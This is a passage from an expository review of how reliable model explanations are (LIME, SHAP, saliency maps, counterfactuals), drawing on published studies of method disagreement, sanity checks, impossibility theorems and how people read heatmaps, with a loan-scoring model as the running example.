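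Even with a fixed seed, the other settings still have to be chosen. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, explained one prediction, "match stick", with four methods, varying one setting of each, and got 12 different maps. For LIME, that setting was the seed. Another method slides a blank patch across the photograph, and larger patches produced larger areas of apparent evidence. They also found that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset do not reflect this sensitivity, so a method's good benchmark score is little guarantee that an individual map is reliable.

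### How the analyst cuts up the image

For images, the analyst must also decide how to divide the picture into the patches that LIME removes. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Two standard programs, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels that look alike. The other methods use the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text, a plain grid, or combinations of the two.

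| Division of the page | Agreement between runs | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means the same order every time. The other two columns measure faithfulness. Insertion starts from a blank page and restores the patches from the highest-ranked down, so a good ranking should make the model's confidence rise early. Deletion removes them in the same order, and confidence should fall early.

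Agreement depends mostly on the number of patches, and is lower with more patches because LIME has to estimate more weights from the same number of copies. The 4 × 4 grid, with only 16 patches, gives the most consistent ranking. An analyst who chose a method for reproducibility alone would therefore pick the grid, even though the text boxes score better on both tests of faithfulness.

The choice between text boxes and SLIC can also hide a fault in the model. Many documents in this collection carry an identification code that gives away their type, and other researchers have found that covering the codes makes models much less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues looked at 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five patches only 5 times, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39th. Two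 analysts could each fix their seed, get repeatable maps, and still disagree about whether the model relies on the codes. The comparison favours text boxes, since it includes only pages where they ranked the code first and leaves out any codes that only SLIC caught.

### Small changes and retrained models

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, extend the question from repeated runs to changes that shouldn't matter much, such as a little noise in the input, a duplicated feature or a minor update to the model. They call the average change in the attribution drift and define reliability as 1/(1 + drift). They report widespread failures in popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. But the faulty bank software that always coloured income red would get a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept that the index complements tests of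 faithfulness and can't replace them.

Retraining causes a deeper problem when two features carry much the same information, because training can then produce equally good models that rely mostly on one or mostly on the other. A faithful ranking must put the features in opposite orders for these two models, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of them unless it declares a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this and reports unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed.

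The result concerns rankings of a feature's overall importance across many cases, and it compares different models. Two analysts examining one fixed model on one application can still agree. But a bank that retrains its model every quarter might report income as the main factor in spring and the debt-to-income ratio in summer, even if only the random seed changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This gives a stable answer about what such models tend to use, but the applicant was refused by one particular model, which may differ from the average.

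### Different methods on one prediction

Analysts often try more than one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

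| Measure | What it reports for two explanations |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The share of the top k features that both lists contain |
| Rank agreement | The share that both lists contain in the same position |
| Sign agreement | The share that both lists contain with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | The share that both lists contain with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | How closely the two orderings of a chosen set of features match |
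| Pairwise rank agreement | The share of pairs from a chosen set that both explanations put in the same order |

The study compared six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. It used eight models and four datasets of criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news stories and photographs.

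The methods disagreed most on the news stories. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both lists. Feature agreement was higher for the defendants, but on this data it is high even by chance. There are only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists share at least three, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average. For several defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same ready-made patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

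Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. People chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. About another third concerned how well an explanation fitted the person's intuition, which amounts to choosing by plausibility.

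The researchers also asked participants how they handled such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had met the problem, seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite algorithm, five described no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The first two groups make up the paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common each response is, but their answers suggest that these practitioners had no standard procedure to follow.

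### Is disagreement an error?

One defense of these methods is that they measure different things. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, while integrated gradients divides the difference in output from a baseline among the features. We have seen income count for or against the same applicant when only the baseline changed. Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this defense. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed strongly.

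One of the data scientists described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. The data scientist called this a clear disagreement and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Yet both could be correct if they compare the applicant with different people. A single bankruptcy counts towards denial when compared with none, and against it when compared with three.

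This defence works for a reader who knows what each method measured and against what baseline. Someone who sees only the picture can't use it, because red and green look the same whatever they stand for. That reader will see a contradiction between two maps where there may be none, and won't suspect from a single map that another could look different. The defence also doesn't cover differences between repeated runs of LIME, which use the same method to estimate the same quantity and differ only in their random samples.

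Disagreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, and methods can agree because they share a fault. Whether an attribution map describes the model therefore has to be tested against the model itself.

### Scrambling the model

One such test is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

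The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Such maps can look convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline.

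In the scrambled network, the signs of the integrated gradients attributions became unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird. It stays visible whatever the gradients are because each pixel's attribution depends partly on its distance from the baseline. Many displays ignore the sign, which hides the part that changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

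Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. A map that stays the same after the model's learned parameters are replaced can't be describing what the model learned. But a program that turned the parameters into meaningless speckle would pass, since new parameters would give new speckle. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image model, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The result shows only that the maps depend on the parameters.

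*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also challenges the failures, showing that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the test: it highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so this test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

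The reply shows that we shouldn't reject a method for every use because it failed one test. But someone with a guided-backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether the map reflects the network or just the photograph, because the object to be recognised also has the clearest edges.

### Models built to mislead

A model can also be designed to mislead attribution methods. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate while their explanations look fair. The technique works because LIME and SHAP run the model on unrealistic inputs.

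A dishonest bank could hide its use of postcodes with a model that first checks whether a form looks like a real application. If it does, the model decides by postcode. If it doesn't, the model uses income and debt. Most of the forms that LIME or SHAP creates would fail the check, so the explanation would colour income and debt and leave the postcode almost blank. Several independent auditors could repeat the analysis, get the same result and wrongly agree that the postcode hardly affects the bank's decisions.

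Zhou and colleagues mention that later researchers tried to make LIME harder to fool by generating more realistic copies. An auditor could probably also catch this bank by changing only the postcode on real applications, as long as the changed forms still looked real.

### What a positive Shapley value leaves open

An accurate attribution of an honest model can still mislead, because people tend to read more into it than the calculation supports. Kumar and colleagues give a simple case with one feature x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

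score = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. A score of 2 is the maximum, and any change to x would lower it, but that person might conclude from the positive value that a higher x would raise the score further.

Kumar and colleagues also consider scores that are the product of independent features, each with an average of zero. With two features, each one's Shapley value is always half the score. If the first feature is 10 and the second is 0.1, the score is 1 and each gets 0.5. Yet adding 1 to the first raises the score by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. The equal shares therefore don't help someone decide which feature to change. They conclude that Shapley values don't suit measuring importance in general, although they accept that the values have a clear meaning in some narrow settings.

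### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are not rare accidents. Been Kim, first author of the paper that calls the experience of an artifact generally uniform, also co-authored the work on impossibility theorems and the randomisation tests, so she knows the weaknesses of these artifacts well.

The theorem covers methods that have completeness, so that their attributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline, and also linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function stood alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a misreading.)

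Two imaginary lenders show why it holds. Each scores applicants on income alone and approves scores of 0 or above.

| Income | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 40 (the applicant) | −1 | −1 |
| 45 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 50 (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |

Income is the only feature, so a complete method must give it the whole difference in output between the applicant and the baseline, which is −1 for both lenders. But raising the applicant's income to 45 would help them with lender A and hurt them with lender B. An officer who sees only the −1 can't tell which lender it came from.

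The same construction works in general. Whatever a model does near the applicant, one can bend it somewhere farther away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution takes any value one likes. Linearity extends this to models with many features. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some cases outside the range that the officer is asking about. In the table, the range is 35 to 45 and the baseline is 50.
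- The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones that behave in any chosen way within the range and follow a few straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Any rule the officer uses to turn attributions into a verdict on whether more income would help has a sensitivity, the rate at which it gives a yes when the answer is yes, and a specificity, the rate at which it gives a no when the answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case of each over all possible models and prove that the two add up to at most 1, which is the total for tossing a coin.

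Lender B may be a worst case that ordinary training seldom produces. Bilodeau and colleagues agree that the theorem can't rule this out, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. No method did on images, but those experiments scored individual pixels, while people read heatmaps by region, so the results are weaker evidence about a heatmap that covers, say, the snow behind a husky.

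If the officer knows that the model is a weighted sum, as in the original loan model, the attribution is enough to work out income's weight. Income got −1 for being 10 below the average, so its weight is 0.1. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small enough change to the input in any model that has a gradient there.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. An officer who wants to know whether an income of 45 would help can enter 45 and read the score. Broader questions take more runs. To learn whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, an analyst can try many random changes to those pixels and check whether the output changes. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially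 with the number of features, so this method works for testing whether a few chosen features matter, but not for finding out which of a photograph's many thousands of pixels do.

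## Do people read a highlight the same way, and does it help them?

Even when a coloured form describes the model accurately, two officers can come away with different beliefs, because each has to work out what the colours mean. Several experiments provide evidence on whether people interpret the colours the same way, although most were designed to answer other questions.

### Why longer words look more important

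*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest kind of reading, judging one word's importance from its highlight. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. Every word had a red background, which was deeper for words that had mattered more to a model judging whether the review was positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

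A program, not a model, chose the shades at random and coloured the sentences differently for each worker. Schuff and colleagues wanted to study how people read highlights in general, rather than the output of one attribution method, and random scores cover all the shades evenly. Real models can also rely on words that a person would not expect to matter, so it was fair to ask workers to interpret a deep red full stop. The workers had no practice round, because the researchers wanted to see whether readings change with experience.

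If people simply read the colours, nothing else about a word should affect its rating. The researchers used a statistical technique that estimates the effect of each factor separately and allows for personal habits, such as rating everything high. The shade had by far the largest effect, as it should. But five other factors also changed the ratings:

| Factor | Effect on the rating | The researchers' suggested reason |
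|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Rose up to about eight letters, then fell | A longer word has a larger coloured area |
| Length of the sentence | Lower in longer sentences | With more shades on show, fewer words look like the maximum |
| Emotional charge of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | People report what would matter to them |
| Place in the experiment | Rose over the 150 sentences | People start cautiously and adjust |
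| Rank of the shade within the sentence | Lower when other words were redder | People judge shades against one another |

One worker gave a full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter, though they acknowledged that the AI had coloured it red.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 new English-speaking workers and integrated gradients from a real classifier. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, but the other effects were less consistent. For example, sentence length affected ratings in the German study but not in the one with integrated gradients, and capital letters affected them only in the German study.

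These results are better evidence that people misread highlights than that they read them differently from one another. If everyone overrates eight-letter words, they will agree about the map but all be wrong. The study also couldn't measure how closely two people agree about one map, because no two workers saw the same colours. Still, some of the effects would make readers disagree. An officer on the first form of the day may read a shade of red as milder than a colleague does after seeing a hundred forms. The effect of emotional charge depends on a reader's own opinions, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that these vary more from person to person than visual effects do.

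### Bars, contours and corrected colours

Some of this distortion comes from how the highlights are drawn, so drawing them differently might remove it. In the study with integrated gradients, each worker saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with a bar for each word, and 50 with corrected colours. The correction used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made their colours lighter or darker to compensate.

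The bars removed the effect of word length because every word gets a bar of the same width, separate from the text. The corrected colours removed the upward drift over time, although the drift under ordinary colours was not statistically significant in this study. They also replaced the distortion from word length with a different one that was just as bad. Most of the other effects remained with both the bars and the corrected colours. The researchers were surprised that people still judged a word against its neighbours even when it had a bar with a fixed top and bottom. A bank could still easily follow part of this advice by printing a bar of fixed width beside each field instead of colouring fields of different sizes.

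*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways of drawing Grad-CAM scores for images. A mask shows only which pixels exceed a threshold, contours join points with equal scores, and a heatmap gives every score its own colour. Participants judged whether each map lined up with an object in the photograph. Their answers depended on the type of drawing, and they used the extra detail in contours and heatmaps. They also accepted maps that extended past the object's edges more readily than maps that covered too little of it. Two colleagues could therefore disagree about a map because one sees it as a mask and the other as a heatmap, even though the scores are identical.

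A highlight can be faithful to the model without lining up with the object. In the husky and wolf experiment, the highlighted snow lined up badly with the animal but correctly showed what the classifier relied on. A drawing style that makes people more willing to say that a map fits the object could even make them less likely to notice when a classifier relies on the background.

### Picture or caption

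*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), another paper with Been Kim as first author, reports an experiment in which people had to draw a conclusion about the model, a harder task than rating one word. The researchers made a set of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, such as the word "cab" under a taxi. They trained four networks on versions of the set that differed in how often the captions were wrong. A network could learn to recognise the object, to read the caption, or to do both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on captions would do badly.

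They then recruited 50 people on Mechanical Turk to assess two of the networks, one network per person. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two attribution methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, people looked at four photographs with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network, and said how confident they were.

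The maps led people to the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. For taxis, the networks relied more on the picture, but people thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with reliable captions. People were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one attribution method led people to the correct answer, the other did not.

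The experiment doesn't show whether errors came from the maps or from how people read them. If a map highlights a taxi's caption when the network recognised the taxi by its shape, even a careful reader will reach the wrong conclusion. The paper also introduces a rival method that scores whole concepts, such as "striped", instead of pixels, but the researchers didn't test whether people read those scores any better. Still, a group that shares a heatmap depends on both the map and people's reading of it, and here the combination was hardly better than chance. Confident people were no more often right, so letting the most confident person decide would not have helped.

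### The map a reader would have drawn

Why do people draw the conclusions they do? Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people treat a model much as they treat another person. Before seeing any explanation, they expect the model to decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible answer. The closer the match with an answer, the more they believe that the model gave it. As a formula:

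P(answer after seeing the map) ∝ P(answer before) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is 1 when the map matches the reader's imagined drawing for that answer and 0 when the two don't overlap. The number λ sets how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse. The sign ∝ means we calculate the right-hand side for every answer, then scale the results to add up to 1.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which an image network had misclassified. In the main experiment, people chose which of two labels the network had given each photograph. One label was correct, and the other was either the network's mistake or a class that it often confuses with the correct one. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and their choices showed what people expect without an explanation. Another 46 also saw saliency maps. In a separate experiment, 137 people outlined the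 parts of each photograph that they thought mattered for one of the labels, and the researchers averaged their drawings.

All six of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Without maps, people guessing the network's answer chose the correct label 73% of the time, so they did expect the network to label the photographs as they would. With maps, their guesses matched the network's answers about 14 percentage points more often when the network was wrong, and about 3 points less often when it was right. This fits the theory, because when the network is wrong, it has usually relied on something that a person would not have circled. On 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's guesses worse.

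Across photographs, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with what people chose. Part of that correlation comes from the guesses people made without maps, which the researchers measured and included in the formula. But the full formula predicted people's choices better than a version that ignored the maps, so the comparison with imagined drawings contributes to its accuracy. It also did better than a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel, and one in which a closer match did not always count for more.

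### Two readers with different expertise

If people read a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would draw themselves, then readers who would draw different maps should reach different conclusions. Suppose a model has labelled a photograph either "song sparrow" or "white-crowned sparrow", and the saliency map covers the bird's head. An experienced birdwatcher would circle the streaked breast to justify "song sparrow" and the striped head to justify "white-crowned sparrow". A beginner would circle the whole bird for both. Neither reader has any idea at first which label the model gave, and λ is 5. The similarities are invented for illustration.

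| Reader | Similarity to own drawing for "song sparrow" | Similarity to own drawing for "white-crowned sparrow" | Belief that the model's label was "white-crowned sparrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatcher | 0.2 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Beginner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

After seeing the same map, the birdwatcher is almost certain and the beginner is no more certain than before. But the birdwatcher's expertise has misled them if the model has learned to label a bird a song sparrow whenever the beak is in view.

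This is an inference from the theory, which Yang and colleagues did not test. Their formula used the average drawing, and they excluded people whose drawings differed too much from it because they thought these people were probably not paying attention. For the correct labels, they excluded 95 of 160 people. Many may well have been careless, but the procedure would also have removed anyone with an unusual but well-founded idea of what matters. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how a typical reader responds, but it doesn't show how much readers differ.

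There is little direct evidence on how expertise affects the way people use highlights. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people using saliency maps of images, and only one examined the readers' knowledge of the subject. In that study, radiologists looked for fractures. The more expert ones did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. The less expert ones did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue for the presence or absence of a fracture. This is only one study, but it suggests that no single type of map would have suited all the radiologists.

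Readers may also differ in what they think a saliency map shows. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps that highlight the evidence for a class from maps that highlight why the model chose one class over another. In a photograph of a husky, fur and four legs are evidence for "husky", but they don't explain why the model chose "husky" over "wolf". Someone who reads one kind of map as the other will misunderstand it, even if every score is correct.

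People also use different methods to read attributions for tables of numbers, which are closer to the loan form. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) collected the strategies people use to predict a model's decisions from attributions, and found that some work better than others. Their computer models of these strategies matched people's predictions better than standard machine-learning stand-ins did. Two officers who apply different strategies to the same coloured form could therefore make different predictions about the next applicant, even if they agree about every colour.

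### Data scientists and their plots

Specialists might read attributions more uniformly because they have learned what the numbers mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used plots of a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The loan formula is a simple model of this kind, in which both curves are straight lines. The plots show the model itself, so their faithfulness isn't in doubt.

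The data came from a 1994 census, and the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data, for example by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The plots showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One said that the plot clearly showed the effect and that it "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

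Several people trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Participants in Krishna and colleagues' study seem to have reasoned similarly, as they often chose between conflicting explanations by the reputation of the method.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, again giving each one of the two tools and a short tutorial, and asked what the axes of the plots meant. For plots that explain a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, and another 16.4% got it partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction or the correct answer. These figures combine both tools, but people using SHAP read their plots less accurately than people using the additive model.

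The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants, so that the least important ones appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, which is reassuring, but they were about as confident in the explanations as everyone else and about as willing to deploy the model. Across the survey, roughly two-thirds of participants considered the model ready for deployment. One participant who saw a rearranged plot wrote a plausible story about how education, marriage and a full-time job lead to a high income.

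People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. So some people can probably read these plots, but when a mixed team looks at the same plot, only a few will know what its numbers represent, and the others may not realise that they don't.

### When highlights help

Misreading a saliency map matters less if the map still helps people. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people who had saliency maps with people who had no explanation. The maps had some benefit in 55% of these studies, no effect in 70%, and some harm in 30%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. They are only a rough guide because they don't reflect the size of the effects, and Müller included studies with small samples or no statistical tests.

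The results are easier to understand if we separate tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. In tasks about the AI, people try to predict or evaluate the model, for instance by guessing its answer or looking for a bias. In tasks about the image, they try to classify the image themselves with the AI's help.

| What people had to do | Did saliency maps help? |
|---|---|
| Identify the areas that affected the prediction | Yes |
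| Find a bug or a bias in the AI | Usually |
| Learn how the AI correctly tells two similar classes apart | Yes, in both studies |
| Understand why the AI confuses two similar classes | No, in all three studies |
| Classify images, whether easy or difficult | Rarely, and mostly in comparison with guessing |
| Learn to classify images, with maps as feedback during training | Yes, in both studies |

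Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image the AI used but not how it used them. That is enough when people only need to know the location, as with a classifier that relies on snow behind the animal. It doesn't help when the AI confuses two kinds of fox, because the map will highlight the fox either way. The same reasoning explains why maps don't help people estimate age from a photograph. People already know to look at the face, but they have trouble judging age from wrinkles.

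Whether maps help also depends on whether the AI is right. They tended to help with tasks about the AI when it was wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to see disease in healthy patients. Other studies found that maps made people more inclined to agree with the AI even when it was wrong.

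All this evidence concerns images, but the distinction also applies to the bank. An auditor checking whether the model relies on postcodes has a task about the AI, and a coloured form could well help. A loan officer deciding whether a customer will repay has the other kind of task, and the same form might only make the officer more likely to go along with the model.

### Can people predict the model?

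The fourth of the five conditions requires readers to predict what the model will do with new inputs, not only to spot a bias. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps modestly improved such predictions. Their 64 participants predicted whether an image network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, and earned a bonus for each correct prediction. For every photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's results, including some of its mistakes. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those 12 examples.

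People with the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Participants with maps also mentioned more of the features that such maps can highlight, so they learned something about what the network responds to, but it helped them only a little with new photographs. The researchers also wondered whether the maps drew attention away from qualities that a map can't highlight.

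When people look at photographs, they can rely on what they see for themselves, so it's hard to tell how much the heatmap helps. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by showing 200 people wavy lines and asking which of two classes, A or B, an AI would assign to each. Somewhere on each line was a stretch with either a peak or a valley, and the simulated AI chose A for a peak and B for a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heatmap to find the stretch that counted. They weren't told the rule, and made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without it.

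The researchers also varied the heatmap's accuracy. One group saw a heatmap that covered exactly the right stretch, while for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay over that stretch.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
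| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People whose heatmaps had 70% or 55% overlap did significantly worse than people with a perfect heatmap, but the results were too uncertain to show whether 85% overlap was also worse. Müller, by contrast, found that in studies with photographs, the quality of saliency maps had surprisingly little effect. This is probably because people could ignore a bad map and look at the picture.

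The most telling evidence on whether people read a highlight the same way comes from the 51 people with perfect heatmaps. Of these, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing, even though all of them had completely faithful highlights, in the same format and with the same training. Only 12 of the 23 successful people could describe the AI's rule. Nine described a wrong one, such as the general trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. If those 23 had discussed how the AI worked, they would have disagreed, although they predicted it about equally well.

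The heatmap format was part of the problem. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured area when asked what the AI looked for, not the line underneath. Every group saw heatmaps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a perfect one helps, or whether a shifted one misleads people or is merely useless. The lines were also artificial, and participants had only a few minutes to learn. Loan officers who use a tool every day might do better, particularly if someone explains what the colours mean.

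Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they did. When the overlap was 70%, 40% still agreed, as did 37% when it was 55%, although nobody in those two groups got more than 15 of the 20 predictions right. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and that correlation was weak to moderate. Researchers still collect such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, reports 65 graduate students' ratings of whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it.

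## What does a counterfactual example tell its reader?

A counterfactual example is another input together with the model's output for it. This leaves readers less to work out than a heatmap, where they have to infer what the colours imply about the model. Suppose the refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 25. The bank could tell them, "With an income of 50 and the same debt, you would have been approved."

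In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving statements like this to people affected by automated decisions. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model returned its score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had specific other values and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible.

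Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. An officer who enters 50 and 25 gets a score of 5 − 5 = 0, which is just enough for approval. A counterfactual that passes this check is certain to be right, but only about the input it describes. We can't be that certain about most heatmaps.

Both lenders from the impossibility theorem could truthfully give this example, although a rise to 45 would help the applicant with one and hurt them with the other. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a similar problem with a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more. Someone who follows the advice to stay longer could stay too long and lose the model's favourable treatment.

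### What the model would do and what would happen

Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual describes what a system believes, which need not match reality. Their examples include the belief that Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a lender's model worked that way, a rejected applicant could have got the loan had they been born in early January. Telling them so would describe the model accurately but give no information about who repays loans.

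A more practical problem is that the explanation assumes everything else stays the same, but acting on it can change other features. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that judges people on income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, so the lender may refuse again even though the applicant now earns the amount in the explanation. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both, so a smaller raise might be enough. In the loan model, suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 50 but borrows 3 to buy a car for the commute. The score is 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, and the bank refuses again.

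The bank may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued for this reason that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended changes, the bank should approve the loan regardless of the new model's output.

Ignoring the links between variables is appropriate for finding mistakes in the data. If the applicant earns 50 but somebody typed 40, the bank's example shows that the mistake decided the outcome. Correcting the typing error changes nothing else about the applicant, so the condition that everything else stays the same holds.

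### Searching for the nearest example

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues have a computer look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the new input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the analyst wants. The first term penalises the difference between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. The search changes only the input and keeps the model's parameters fixed. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

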